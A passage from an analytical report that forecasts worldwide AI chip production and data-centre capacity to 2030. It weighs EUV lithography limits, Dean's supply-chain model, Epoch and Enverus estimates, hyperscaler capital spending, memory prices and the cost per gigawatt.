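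The check depends on the accuracy of Enverus's share, and only subscribers can see how Enverus derived it. If the true share were closer to Epoch's 10 to 12 per cent, each gigawatt would need at most 2.4 machines, and the ceiling would be about 290 GW or higher. But Epoch's figure probably understates AI's use of EUV, because it covers only the logic in accelerators and excludes their memory and the CPUs and network chips around them.

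Changes in memory production could instead lower the ceiling. ASML expects memory makers to use more EUV as they replace several exposures on older machines with a single EUV exposure. If each memory wafer needed seven EUV passes, a gigawatt would take about 2.4 million passes, and Patel's ceiling would fall to about 170 GW.

### What share will AI get?

Enverus expects AI's share of EUV passes to reach about 30 per cent by 2030. It assumes that other buyers will largely keep their current capacity, so AI will grow mainly through newly installed machines. Thirty per cent of Patel's 200 GW is 60 GW a year.

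The table shows how the ceiling changes with AI's share. The last column assumes that ASML makes 110 machines a year from 2028 and that average throughput rises by 13 per cent, the same as the increase in rated speed of its new model.

| AI's share of EUV passes | GW a year with 600 machines | GW a year with 700 machines | GW a year with 750 faster machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 51 | 60 | 73 |
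| 50% | 86 | 100 | 121 |
| 70% | 120 | 140 | 170 |

Enverus's 30 per cent share for AI in 2030 looks low. If additions grow 2.5-fold in 2026, the 33 million H100e added that year will need about 31 GW of facility power at the B200's ratio of power to computing capacity. At Patel's figure of 3.5 lithography machines per gigawatt, making those chips would take about 110 machines, more than a third of those now in use. AI would then have passed Enverus's 2030 share four years early, unless each gigawatt takes fewer machines than Patel thinks.

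TSMC's revenue also suggests a larger share. High-performance computing, which includes AI accelerators, brought in 68 per cent of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 21 per cent for smartphones. But the category also includes ordinary server and PC processors, and because AI chips sell for high prices, their share of wafers is smaller than their share of revenue. TSMC may also choose not to meet all the demand for AI chips. According to Patel, the company prefers to allocate wafers to CPUs, whose sales it considers steadier, before faster-growing accelerators.

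On Patel's figures, TSMC and other chipmakers would need about 460,000 wafers a month at 3 nm or its successors for AI alone at a 50 per cent share, and 275,000 at 30 per cent. The larger figure is three times the interviewer's round number for 3 nm production. TSMC's 2 nm lines and new 3 nm factories will supply part of the increase, but reaching a 50 per cent share depends on factories as much as on ASML's lithography machines.

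### Could older factories help?

AI companies have often found substitutes for things in short supply. When grid connections ran short, for instance, data-centre owners installed gas turbines. The interviewer proposed similarly avoiding the need for EUV machines by making accelerators in 7 nm factories, which can print their patterns with deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. ASML makes about 130 immersion machines, the most advanced DUV type, each year and plans 30 per cent more capacity for them in 2027.

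Patel thinks this could happen if AI companies become desperate for computing capacity, but expects it to stay limited. Older processes fit less computing on each die, so a model has to run across more chips, and moving data between chips is much slower than moving it within one. For example, Patel says Blackwell systems can run some large models about 20 times as fast as Hopper systems, a much larger gap than their rated speeds suggest.

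As Patel acknowledges, however, those two generations use the same process node, so much of the gain came from better design and networking. A new 7 nm chip could use some of those improvements. Older factories could therefore add useful capacity, though each unit of computing would cost more and use more electricity.

High-NA EUV, which prints finer features in one exposure, will probably arrive too late to change the 2030 total much. Samsung plans to use it in volume production from 2028, but TSMC does not plan to start until around 2030.

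### Why does Enverus expect only 25 GW?

In Enverus's base case, AI chip production rises from about 1.2 GW in 2023 to 25 GW in 2030. Its scenarios for 2030 range from 18 to 35 GW. Applying Enverus's 30 per cent share to Patel's ceiling gives 60 GW, more than twice the base case. Enverus's public summary does not define its gigawatts. Patel refers to "data center capacity", which is closer to facility power, though it may exclude cooling.

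Enverus's figures seem to fit chip power better than facility power, though this is an inference. At the H100's ratio, 1.2 GW of facility power would support only about 840,000 H100e. Epoch counts 1.6 million for 2022 and 2023 together, and sales grew so quickly during 2023 that most of them must belong to that year. If the 1.2 GW is chip power, it corresponds to between 1 and 1.7 million H100e, which is much closer to Epoch's count. The later figures also fit chip power better. If the 25 GW were facility power, it would be less than the 31 GW that AI chips sold in 2026 may need, so production would have to fall before 2030.

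Scaling up from 2025 gives a similar estimate. If the number of EUV machines grows from 250 to 700 and AI's share rises from about 22 to 30 per cent, AI's EUV passes would increase by a factor of 3.7. The accelerators added in 2025 draw between 6.5 and 9.5 GW of chip power, so the same growth would bring annual additions to between 24 and 35 GW in 2030.

If Enverus means chip power, its base case equals about 50 GW of facility power, with a range of 36 to 70 GW. Patel's 60 GW is within that range, and the remaining difference is smaller than the uncertainty about machine speed alone. If Enverus means facility power, even its highest scenario is well below 60 GW, and none of the gap comes from a difference in units.

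The agreement at 50 to 60 GW depends on the 30 per cent share, which AI may already have passed. The amount of computing those gigawatts provide will also depend on the chips' efficiency. At the B200's computing per watt, 60 GW of chips would provide 63 million H100e. Computing per watt improved by about 27 per cent a year between the A100 of 2020 and the B200 of 2024. If that rate continues from 2025, 60 GW of the chips sold in 2030 would provide about 210 million H100e. Continuing 2.5-fold growth would require 1.3 billion H100e that year.

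The figure of 210 million is optimistic if wafers are the limit, because designers would also have to get more computing from each wafer. Computing per die rose by only a quarter from the H100 to the B200.

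## How is a projection of the total built from the supply chain?

Packaging, memory, wafers and chip efficiency all limit the total, but each is measured in a different unit. To combine them, a forecaster can estimate the processor area the industry will make each year, multiply it by the computing power per unit of area, and add the result to the installed stock. The most detailed public model of this kind is Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025), which supports AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress from the forecasting group AI Futures Project. Dean projected that the world's stock would grow from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027.

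### Two growth rates

In Dean's model, chip efficiency, meaning computing power per unit of die area, grows by a factor of 1.35 a year. Chip production, meaning total die area counted in H100-sized chips, grows by a factor of 1.65. Most of a B200's advantage over an H100 comes from having two dies instead of one, so separating efficiency from production avoids counting that gain twice. The two factors multiply to 2.23, which Dean rounds to 2.25. Dean rates chips by their performance at 16-bit precision, where a B200 counts as 2.5 H100 equivalents (H100e), the same as at 8-bit.

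The efficiency rate continues a historical trend that Epoch AI had measured. Dean checked it against Nvidia's plans. He expected a Rubin chip to perform six times as many operations per second as an H100 on 2.4 times the die area, which is a gain of 2.5 times per unit of area in three years, or about 1.35 times a year. Part of the sixfold figure is guesswork. Dean estimates that Rubin will have 2.4 times the performance of the B200, and attributes this to 1.2 times the die area, a gain of 1.7 times from the move to a 3 nm process and 1.1 times from everything else, but those three factors multiply to only 2.24.

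The production rate depends on packaging and memory. TSMC had expanded its packaging capacity 2.5-fold in 2024 and planned to expand it 1.6-fold a year through 2026. SK Hynix also expected demand for HBM to grow 1.6-fold a year. Dean thought both kinds of capacity would grow faster than this, doubling every year. Dean then divided the factor of two by 1.2, because newer packages and taller memory stacks are harder to make, and took the result of about 1.67 as 1.65.

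By the earlier estimates, TSMC's CoWoS capacity grew nearly 1.9-fold in 2025 and should grow about 1.8-fold in 2026, between the company's plan and Dean's guess. The allowance for difficulty is harder to judge. A CoWoS wafer holds about 30 H100 dies or 32 B200 dies, so the move to Blackwell did not use more packaging per die, although the much larger packages planned for 2028 would. For memory, the allowance covers the difficulty of stacking but not the growing amount on each chip. Dean's list of future chips includes a version of Rubin with 768 gigabytes, four times as much as a B200.

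The model also needs a starting quantity. For 2024, Dean estimated that Nvidia had shipped about 3 million H100e, because its ten largest customers took about 1.8 million, which seemed to be 60 per cent of Nvidia's total. Google, Amazon, AMD and others added roughly 2 million. The resulting total of 5 million is close to the 4.9 million that Epoch's later data imply.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
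|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Die area made (million H100-sized chips) | 3 | 5.5 | 9 | 16 | 25 |
| Computing per unit of area (H100 = 1) | 0.66 | 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.64 | 2.4 |
| Annual additions (million H100e) | 2 | 5 | 11 | 25 | 60 |
| Installed stock at end of year (million H100e) | 4 | 8.5 | 18 | 40 | 100 |
| Cost per H100e, excluding buildings | $50,000 | $40,000 | $25,000 | $20,000 | $15,000 |
| Total spending on AI data centres | $110bn | $270bn | $400bn | $600bn | $1,000bn |
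| Facility power per H100e (watts) | 1,300 | 1,000 | 750 | 700 | 550 |
| Total facility power (GW) | 5 | 9 | 15 | 29 | 62 |

For 2025, the calculation runs as follows:

9 million H100-sized chips × 1.22 = 11 million H100e added

8.5 million in stock + 11 million added − about 1.5 million retired = 18 million H100e

Dean assumes that chips remain usable for about four years, so retirements remove only a few million H100e before 2028.

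The efficiency row rises more smoothly than real chips improve. A B200 provides only 1.25 times as much computing per unit of die area as an H100, but the model uses 1.64 for the average chip in 2026, before Rubin could have reached customers in large numbers. At 1.25, the 16 million units of die area in 2026 would yield 20 million H100e instead of 25 million.

The 2027 figure of 2.4 is also above the trend value of 2.2. Dean raised it because, in the AI 2027 scenario, AI companies automate part of chip design that year and make more chips specialised for inference. This is the only adjustment in the production model based on the scenario's predictions about AI progress, and it accounts for about 5 million of the 60 million H100e added in 2027.

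### What happens if one rate changes?

The calculations below start from Dean's figures for 2025 and apply constant growth rates for two years, ignoring further retirements. The first row is therefore slightly below Dean's own 100 million.

| Assumption | Growth in additions per year | Added in 2027 (million H100e) | Stock at end of 2027 (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dean's rates: efficiency 1.35, production 1.65 | 2.23 | 55 | 97 |
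| Packaging and memory grow 1.6 times, less the same allowance for difficulty | 1.80 | 36 | 73 |
| Packaging and memory double, with no allowance | 2.70 | 80 | 128 |
| Efficiency grows 1.2 times instead of 1.35 | 1.98 | 43 | 83 |

If Dean had used TSMC's plan and SK Hynix's demand forecast without adjustment, the projected 2027 stock would have been a quarter smaller. The same change would cut additions in 2030 by two-thirds, because the lower rate compounds for three more years. So far the higher rates look more accurate. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts growth in computing capacity over the latest year at 2.6 times, which is close to the rate in the row with no allowance for difficulty.

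### The slowdown after 2027

Dean does not expect wafers to limit production before 2028. In 2023 TSMC's 5 nm and 3 nm lines processed about 2.5 million wafers, enough for 70 million working chips the size of an H100, and accelerators used roughly 3 per cent of that capacity. After 2027, Dean expects wafer limits to slow annual growth in chip production from a factor of 1.65 to about 1.25.

The forecast gives this last figure without a derivation, and Dean's other numbers do not require it. If TSMC's lines expand by 15 per cent a year, as Dean assumes, they could make about 122 million H100-sized chips in 2027, and accelerators would take 20 per cent of that capacity. Production could then keep growing by a factor of 1.65 a year until 2030 if accelerators took 60 per cent of the lines by that date. If it grew by a factor of 1.25, they would take only 26 per cent. The slower rate therefore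 implies that AI chips displace few of TSMC's other products after 2027. Enverus similarly assumes a 30 per cent share of EUV capacity, a share that AI may already have passed.

A shortage of 3 nm lines alone could still cause a slowdown, and the size of that slowdown greatly affects the 2030 total. The next table extends Dean's model by three years, keeping efficiency growth at 1.35 and the four-year chip life. It also uses Dean's trend for facility power per H100e, which falls by a factor of 1.26 a year.

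| | Production grows 1.25 times a year | Production grows 1.65 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| Added in 2028 (million H100e) | 101 | 134 |
| Added in 2029 (million H100e) | 171 | 298 |
| Added in 2030 (million H100e) | 288 | 663 |
| Stock at end of 2030 (million H100e) | 620 | 1,150 |
| Facility power at end of 2030 (GW) | 216 | 377 |

Dean's power figures are lower than the ratios given earlier imply. Dean allows 1,700 watts of data-centre power for a B200, or 680 watts per H100e. Using twice the chip's rated power instead gives 960 watts per H100e and raises the two totals in the last row to about 305 and 530 GW.

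The faster case would also be very hard to manufacture. Even with Dean's lower power figures, it adds about 180 GW in 2030 alone, close to Patel's theoretical ceiling of 200 GW if every EUV machine were used for AI.

### Epoch's range for chip production

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* (2024) addressed the narrower question of how large a single training run could become by 2030. Epoch concluded that electricity would probably limit training runs first and chip manufacturing second. It also estimated that production of AI chips could grow by a factor of 1.3 to 2 each year until 2030. Dean's rate of 1.65 is in the middle of that range, and the slower rate for the years after 2027 is just below it.

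Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, turned the range into a number of chips made in 2030:

low: 2 million chips × 1.3⁵ = 7.4 million

high: 4.5 million chips × 2⁵ = 144 million

The high figure is almost 20 times the low one. Most of the gap comes from compounding, since growing by a factor of 2 a year instead of 1.3 makes an 8.6-fold difference over five years. The rest comes from the starting quantities, both of which count only Nvidia's H100s and leave out TPUs and other accelerators. The low starting quantity is an estimate of shipments in 2024. The high one adds the half million H100s shipped in 2023 to an assumed production of a million a quarter in 2024, so it is a two-year total used as one year's production. Even the 4 million assumed for 2024 is hard to reconcile with Jensen Huang's later statement that all Hopper shipments outside China had reached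 4 million by October 2025. Also, five years of growth from 2024 lead to 2029, not 2030.

These faults matter little for Pilz and colleagues' purpose, which was to find out whether the world could make enough chips for a single AI supercomputer with 2 million of them in 2030. The supercomputer would need between 1 and 27 per cent of that year's production, so there would be enough chips at either end of the range.

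The range is much less informative as a forecast of the world total. Pilz and colleagues cite a trend in which the 16-bit speed of a typical AI chip grows by a factor of 1.38 a year, or fivefold in five years. If the average chip starts out as fast as an H100, production in 2030 would be between 37 million and 720 million H100e. The lower figure is barely above the 33 million that the industry may add this year, so annual production would have to almost stop growing after 2026. The upper figure is higher than even the faster extension of Dean's model.

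### Europe 2031 and the revised AI Futures Project forecast

*Compute Forecast* (2026) is part of Europe 2031, a scenario by Daan Juijn and colleagues about Europe's position in AI. It gives a single path instead of a range, reaching about 370 GW of AI computing worldwide by 2031, up from about 30 GW of data-centre capacity at the start of 2026. They expect growth to slow from about 2.2 times a year now to 1.25 times by 2031, mainly because of the shortage of EUV lithography.

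Much of that slowdown has to come early. If capacity grows 2.2-fold in 2026, it will reach 66 GW by the end of the year, and it then needs to grow only 1.4-fold a year on average to reach the 2031 total. If it grows 1.25-fold in 2031, it will be about 300 GW at the end of 2030 and will increase by a net 75 GW or so in 2031.

The 300 GW figure is very close to the slower extension of Dean's model once both use the same ratio of facility power to chip power, but the two projections are not independent. Europe 2031 draws heavily on the AI Futures Project, which put the 2030 total at 435 GW in a 2025 spreadsheet, and cites forthcoming work by the same group for its slower growth. An earlier draft gave the group's revised total as 300 GW by 2030, then fitted a logistic curve (an S-shaped curve that flattens as it nears a limit) and extended it by one year to reach 373 GW. The published version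 omits the 300 GW figure but keeps the 373 GW one.

The older spreadsheet total of 435 GW does not seem to include the slowdown that Dean describes. With Dean's power figures, a production growth factor of 1.25 after 2027 gives 216 GW in 2030, or about 245 GW if no chips retire. A factor of 1.65 gives 377 GW, or about 405 GW without retirements. All four figures are below 435 GW. If the draft is right, the AI Futures Project has cut its forecast by almost a third, and much of the cut may come from applying a limit that Dean already expected in 2025.

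The group's later publications do not show what it now assumes. The announcement of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that recommends a course of action instead of predicting one, contains no total for computing capacity. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), in which the group revised its forecasts of AI progress, uses input data that its authors last updated in December 2025. One of them had since raised their forecast of AI capex, which would point to a higher total. The 300 GW figure is therefore second-hand evidence of the group's view, and the assumptions behind it are unclear.

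Europe 2031 also compares its total with what the world's EUV machines could make. It estimates that about 700 machines could support 780–870 GW of new AI capacity between 2026 and 2031, so half of their time would yield 390–430 GW. That is enough for the projected total, but only if AI gets a large share of the machines' time and the chips are long-lived. At a 30 per cent share, the machines would yield about 235–260 GW, which is too little even with the 30 GW that existed at the start. If chips last only four years, all 373 GW in use at the end of 2031 would have to be made in 2028 or later, on top of at least 60 GW made in 2026 and 2027. Factories would then have to make at least 433 GW in total, slightly more than half of the machines' time would yield.

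### What the models leave out

None of these projections treats retirement in detail. Dean at least gives chips a fixed life of four years, but owners decide when to retire a chip by comparing what it earns with what it costs to run. During a shortage they may keep old chips longer. Where electricity is scarce, they may scrap working chips early to make room for new ones that do more computing per watt. Retirement removes a larger share of the total as additions slow. In the slower extension of Dean's model, it removes about 6 per cent of the H100e in 2030. If additions instead stayed at 60 million a year after 2027, it would remove 14 per cent.

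Prices also have almost no role in the projection. Dean's cost per H100e falls every year, from $40,000 in 2024 to $15,000 in 2027, even though packaging and memory are scarce throughout. Scarcity tends to raise prices, which gives suppliers a reason to expand faster than planned, as TSMC has done, but also reduces how much hardware a given budget buys. At $20,000 per H100e, the capacity added in 2027 would cost $1.2 trillion, not including buildings.

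Dean's spending row may be too low even at the lower price. Sixty million H100e at $15,000 each would cost $900 billion, leaving $100 billion of the projected trillion for buildings, cooling and power equipment. Pilz and colleagues estimate that a data-centre facility costs about $10 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, facilities for the 33 GW that Dean projects will be added in 2027 would cost about $330 billion.

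Each model also assumes that someone will buy whatever the factories make. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, uncertain returns lead investors to expand in steps, deciding on each round only after they see what products from the previous one earn. Larger projects also take longer to complete, which delays each decision. These delays could hold growth below what packaging and wafer supply allow, and a production model would not account for them.

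The projections could be too low because, apart from Dean's small adjustment for 2027, they assume that people will keep designing chips and building factories at roughly the current speed. The AI Futures Project's timelines model also leaves out the possibility that AI will speed up hardware research or chip production, although two of its authors adjust their personal forecasts for it. By 2030, such a speedup could affect chip design more than the number of chips, because new factories and lithography machines take years to build.

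Demand is the more immediate uncertainty. Dean's spending figure for 2027, $1 trillion, is roughly what the projected hardware would cost, not an estimate of what buyers will be able to spend. If spending stayed at the $600 billion projected for 2026, with the same cost per H100e and the same share going to buildings, buyers could afford 36 million H100e in 2027 instead of 60 million. The stock would end the year at about 76 million, even if there were enough packaging, memory and wafers for 100 million.

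## How much computing capacity does announced spending buy?

The largest buyers of AI hardware tell investors how much they expect to spend, usually for the current year and more vaguely for the next. A simple calculation turns those budgets into computing capacity:

annual additions = capex × share spent on AI servers ÷ cost per H100e

Dividing capital spending by the cost of a gigawatt of data centre capacity gives how many gigawatts the spending adds. The new capacity lags the spending, because servers take a quarter or two to start running and companies pay for buildings a year or more before they fill them.

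### A worked example for 2025

Dean used this method in April 2025 to estimate how many chips each large company would acquire that year. For each company, Dean started with the share of 2024 capex spent on AI servers, as estimated by the research firm Omdia, and assumed that this share would rise.

| Company | Announced for 2025 | Share on AI servers | Cost per H100e | H100e added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
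| Microsoft | $80bn | 70% | $23,000 | 2.4 million |
| Amazon | $100bn | 48% | $22,000 | 2.2 million |
| Alphabet | $75bn | 58% | $20,000 | 2.2 million |
| Meta | $65bn | 54% | $22,000 | 1.6 million |

For Microsoft, 70 per cent of $80 billion is $56 billion, which buys 2.4 million H100e at $23,000 each. Dean added 1.3 million for Elon Musk's company xAI, which had announced about $30 billion for AI servers alone.

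The result depends heavily on two guesses, the share of capex spent on AI servers and the price per H100e. In 2024 Microsoft spent 55 per cent of its capex on AI servers and paid about $39,000 per H100e. At that share and price, $80 billion would have bought only 1.1 million H100e. Most of the difference comes from the price, which Dean expected to fall by 41 per cent in a year, presumably because Blackwell was replacing Hopper. Google already paid about $22,000 per H100e in 2024, thanks to its TPUs, so Dean expected a much smaller fall in Google's price.

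The five companies' additions come to 9.7 million H100e, or 88 per cent of the 11 million that Dean projected for the whole world. Their share in 2024 was 65 per cent. The 1.3 million left in Dean's projection looks too small for Oracle, CoreWeave, China and everyone else, so either the company estimates were too high or the world total was too low. Epoch later estimated 13.3 million for the world, which suggests that Dean's total was too low.

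### What companies plan to spend

Companies have raised their 2026 spending plans during the year. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) collects the guidance that the four largest spenders gave investors.

| Company | 2026 capex, as of January | 2026 capex, as of October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200bn | $220bn |
| Alphabet | $175–185bn | $195–205bn |
| Meta | $115–135bn | $135–145bn |
| Microsoft | $140bn or more (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170bn |
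| Total | $640bn or more | $720–740bn |

The four had spent just over $515 billion by the end of September, so they need to spend another $205–225 billion in the last quarter to meet their plans for the year. They spent a record $210 billion in the third quarter. Meta would need the largest percentage increase, spending 41 to 70 per cent more in the fourth quarter than in the third. Some of this year's planned spending may therefore move into 2027.

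Guidance for 2027 still mostly lacks figures. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Microsoft expects its capex growth to speed up in the first half of 2027, according to 钛媒体's *微软CFO：预计2027财年下半年资本支出将加速增长*. Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend about $1 trillion in total.

TrendForce expects nine cloud companies, including Oracle and four Chinese firms, to spend $957 billion in 2026 and more than $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. Spending would grow by 106 per cent in 2026 and 60 per cent in 2027, compared with the 50 per cent TrendForce had earlier expected for 2027. Morgan Stanley's September forecast was lower, at $1.2 trillion for cloud capital spending worldwide.

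Companies have long-term commitments for later years but few budgets. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet's filing lists $1.08 trillion of commitments, some running past 2031. About $924 billion is for future purchases, and the other $152 billion is mainly for leases that have not yet started. Adding these commitments to future capex would count much of the money twice, because it will become capex when suppliers deliver. Some of the money also pays for energy, which is a running cost. The commitments suggest that Alphabet expects to keep spending heavily, but they don't show whether it and its rivals can finance such plans.

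### How much of the money reaches AI servers?

Amazon's capex covers its retail business as well as its cloud division, AWS. In the third quarter of 2026 AWS accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion, or 65 per cent. Part of the AWS spending pays for buildings and for ordinary servers, whose use is also growing. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that customers who buy AI services also buy more conventional computing.

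Other companies break down their spending differently. Alphabet spent about 65 per cent of its technical infrastructure budget on servers and networking equipment and 35 per cent on data centres. Yicai's *微软最新财报出炉* (2026) reported that Microsoft put about three-quarters of its $45.2 billion quarterly capex into short-lived assets, mainly CPUs and GPUs. Neither company separates AI servers from other equipment, so the 65 per cent and three-quarters figures are upper limits on the AI server share that Dean's method requires.

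Growth raises the share of spending that goes on buildings. Patel said in March that much of Alphabet's 2026 budget, then about $180 billion, would pay for data centres due in 2027 and deposits on gas turbines for 2028 and 2029. Suppose that each gigawatt needs $10 billion of buildings and $40 billion of hardware, and that a company pays for the buildings a year before the hardware. With no growth, buildings would take 20 per cent of its budget. If the company adds 1.7 times as much capacity each year as the year before, they take 30 per cent, which is close to Alphabet's 35 per cent. If its annual additions then stopped growing, the same budget would buy about 14 per cent more hardware, because less of it would go on buildings for the following year.

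### A range for 2026 and 2027

The next table assumes that AI servers take 50 to 65 per cent of capex. In the low case, the cost stays at $22,000 per H100e, the average in Dean's 2025 estimates. In the high case, chips become 30 per cent more cost-effective each year, so the cost falls to about $17,000 in 2026 and $13,000 in 2027.

| Buyers and year | Capex | Low case (million H100e) | High case (million H100e) |
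|---|---|---|---|
| Four largest companies, 2026 | $720–740bn | 16 | 28 |
| TrendForce's nine companies, 2026 | $957bn | 22 | 37 |
| Four largest companies, 2027 | about $1,000bn | 23 | 50 |
| TrendForce's nine companies, 2027 | about $1,530bn | 35 | 76 |

Dean's average cost seems reasonable in hindsight. TrendForce's growth rate implies that the nine companies spent about $465 billion in 2025. At $22,000 each, the 13.3 million H100e added worldwide that year would have cost $293 billion, or 63 per cent of that sum. The nine companies must have spent a smaller share than this on the chips, because other buyers paid for some of them.

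The nine-company range for 2026 includes the 33 million H100e that 2.5-fold growth would give. For 2027, even the high case is below the trend figure of 83 million, although buyers outside the nine companies would add to the total. If Morgan Stanley's figure of $1.2 trillion is more accurate, the low case for 2027 falls to 27 million.

Sales of AI servers provide a more direct estimate because they do not require guessing how much of each budget goes to other things. TrendForce expects AI server revenue to approach $920 billion in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026). Dividing that revenue by the same two costs gives 42 to 71 million H100e, which should include purchases by every buyer.

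This estimate is also close to the 40 to 61 million that TSMC's packaging lines might support in 2027. The two estimates are not fully independent, because TrendForce tracks the supply chain and probably allows for shortages in its revenue forecast. Still, their closeness suggests that spending and manufacturing capacity would allow similar growth next year. If buyers spend more than the factories can absorb, much of the excess will raise prices instead of adding computing capacity.

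### Leases and double counting

Capex figures can leave out capacity that a company will use. Meta has agreed to own 20 per cent of data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, and it will lease the finished sites from 2028 and 2029. Its partners will pay about $33 billion of this. Fitzgerald was unsure whether even Meta's own 20 per cent would appear in its reported capex.

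Definitions of capex also differ. In July, the data company FactSet estimated 2026 hyperscaler capex at nearly $800 billion, including finance leases and customers' prepayments, according to EconoTimes' *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (2026). The four largest companies' guidance that month totaled $720–745 billion. Part of the gap may be because FactSet counted a different set of companies.

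Adding up companies' capital spending (capex) can count the same chips twice. Microsoft cut its 2026 capex forecast from $175 billion to $170 billion in October because suppliers had delayed some contracts for GPU capacity until the first half of 2027, according to 金融界's *部分GPU算力合同延期* (2026). A delay by outside suppliers can only reduce Microsoft's capex if the company includes some rented capacity in that figure, probably as finance leases. Because the suppliers also have to buy the GPUs, adding the capex of specialist cloud companies to Microsoft's would count some chips in both budgets.

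The $5 billion cut is a poor measure of this overlap because it covers only the contracts that slipped. Google's capex also omits the TPU systems it sells to other companies, because it counts them as inventory, even though its suppliers still have to make the chips. The AI server revenue estimate avoids much of this trouble because each sale should appear in it once, whoever finances the purchase.

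### Memory prices

Higher memory prices are making each dollar buy less. Patel estimated in March that memory would take about 30 per cent of the large technology companies' capex in 2026. At that share, if memory prices doubled, the same equipment would cost 1.3 times as much. That would cancel a year of the usual improvement in chips' value for money and leave the cost per H100e unchanged, as in the low case above. If memory prices tripled, the equipment would cost 1.6 times as much and the same budget would buy 38 per cent less of it.

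Increases of this size are plausible. Patel said ordinary memory prices had already roughly tripled, and expected memory makers to double or triple them again. TrendForce links its forecast for AI server revenue partly to higher component costs. Microsoft said its higher capex early next year would include higher memory and storage costs. But HBM prices may not follow ordinary memory prices. Nvidia was also negotiating three-year contracts with memory makers, which could protect its customers from some of the increase.

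Part of this year's growth in spending may therefore be inflation. If memory accounts for 30 per cent of the nine companies' $957 billion and its price has doubled, half of the memory spending, about $144 billion, buys no additional hardware. At the old prices, total spending would have grown by about 75 per cent instead of 106, close to the 70 per cent growth in hyperscalers' spending in earlier years. The exact split between price and quantity is uncertain, but a forecast that combines the full 106 per cent with the usual gain in computing power per dollar would overstate the growth in capacity.

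### What does a gigawatt cost?

Published costs per gigawatt look inconsistent mainly because they include different things. The table compares some of them with figures derived from capex and from Dean's costs and power requirements.

| Estimate | $bn per GW of facility power | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Pilz and colleagues | 10 | The data-centre facility, without the hardware inside |
| Dean's figures for 2025 | 33 | AI hardware, without buildings |
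| Dean's figures for 2027 | 27 | AI hardware, without buildings |
| Nine companies' capex in 2025, divided by world additions | 24–36 | All their spending, including non-AI, but not other buyers' |
| Patel | about 50 | A whole data centre with Nvidia's Rubin systems |

Patel gave no breakdown of the $50 billion. If $10 billion of it is for the facility, the hardware costs $40 billion. If computing per watt keeps improving by 27 per cent a year, a gigawatt of facility power would run about 1.7 million H100e of new chips in 2027, compared with 1.05 million for the B200. The hardware would then cost about $24,000 per H100e, slightly more than Dean estimated for 2025, so Patel's figure supports the low case.

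Rents provide a check on these costs. According to Patel, deploying an H100 costs about $1.40 an hour over five years, including networking, staff, the data centre and the cost of credit. That is about $61,000 per chip, or $44 billion for a gigawatt of them. At a rent of $2 an hour, the same gigawatt earns $12.5 billion a year, within the $10–13 billion range that Patel and the interviewer used. At $10 billion a year, a Rubin data centre that cost $50 billion to build would earn back only its construction cost in five years, leaving nothing for electricity. Owners must therefore expect higher rents for Rubin or a working life of more than five years.

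At $50 billion per gigawatt, the nine companies' forecast spending would buy at most 19 GW in 2026 and 31 GW in 2027, even if all of it went on AI. The 50 GW that SemiAnalysis expects data-centre owners to add in 2027 would cost $2.5 trillion at the same rate, about $1 trillion more than the nine companies' forecast spending that year. Other buyers will supply some of the difference, and companies will have paid for some of the buildings in 2026. Some of the 50 GW may also be used for cheaper equipment or stand empty for a while.

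### Extending the calculation beyond 2027

Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that annual additions grow 2.2-fold when spending rises by 70 per cent and value for money improves by 30 per cent. This does not depend on the cost of any particular chip. Applied to 2025's additions, the rule gives about 29 million new H100e in 2026. The total stock then grows about 2.5-fold to 49 million, in the middle of Epoch's range of two to three times. If spending instead grows by TrendForce's figure of 106 per cent, the stock grows 2.8-fold if value for money improves by the usual 30 per cent, and 2.4-fold if memory prices cancel that improvement.

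The rule is harder to apply to 2030 because the sums become so large. If the nine companies' capex grew by 70 per cent a year from 2026, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030. If computing capacity per dollar improved by 30 per cent a year, capex would have to reach about $13 trillion to keep annual additions to capacity growing 2.5-fold a year. Epoch estimated in May that $1 trillion was almost 1 per cent of the world's annual output, so these budgets would equal roughly 7 and 12 per cent of present output. Epoch thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI had started to speed up the economy dramatically.

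Even with enough money, buying faster may cost more per chip. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, includes this effect as an adjustment cost. The model chooses a path of investment that maximises the long-run value of consumption, so it describes what would be worth building under its assumptions rather than what companies will do. Its investment equation implies that rapid expansion multiplies the ordinary cost of new capacity by:

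[(1 + a·x)^χ − 1] ÷ (χ·a·x)

Here x is the capacity bought in a year as a fraction of the existing stock, a sets the strength of the effect, and χ (chi) sets how steeply costs rise. Epoch considers values of χ above 2, citing how long chip factories take to build and the difficulty of expanding the supply of specialised equipment. With χ = 3 and a = 1, chosen only for illustration, adding half the existing stock in a year costs 1.6 times the ordinary price, doubling the stock costs 2.3 times, and tripling it costs 4.3 times. The model therefore tends to spread investment over more years than it would at constant prices.

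Such penalties were hard to see in 2025. Capacity additions grew so much faster than capex that spending per H100e seems to have fallen by more than a third. Suppliers could still expand packaging quickly and take wafers from phones and PCs. This year's memory prices look much more like the rising costs in GATE. According to Patel, new memory factories will not help much until late 2027 or 2028, so the usual 30 per cent annual gain is doubtful until then.

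## Can electricity supply and construction keep up?

Forecasters who start with building sites instead of chips list the data centres that companies have announced or begun, then estimate how much of each will have power by a given date:

capacity in operation = sum over all sites of (planned capacity × chance of completion × share with power by that date)

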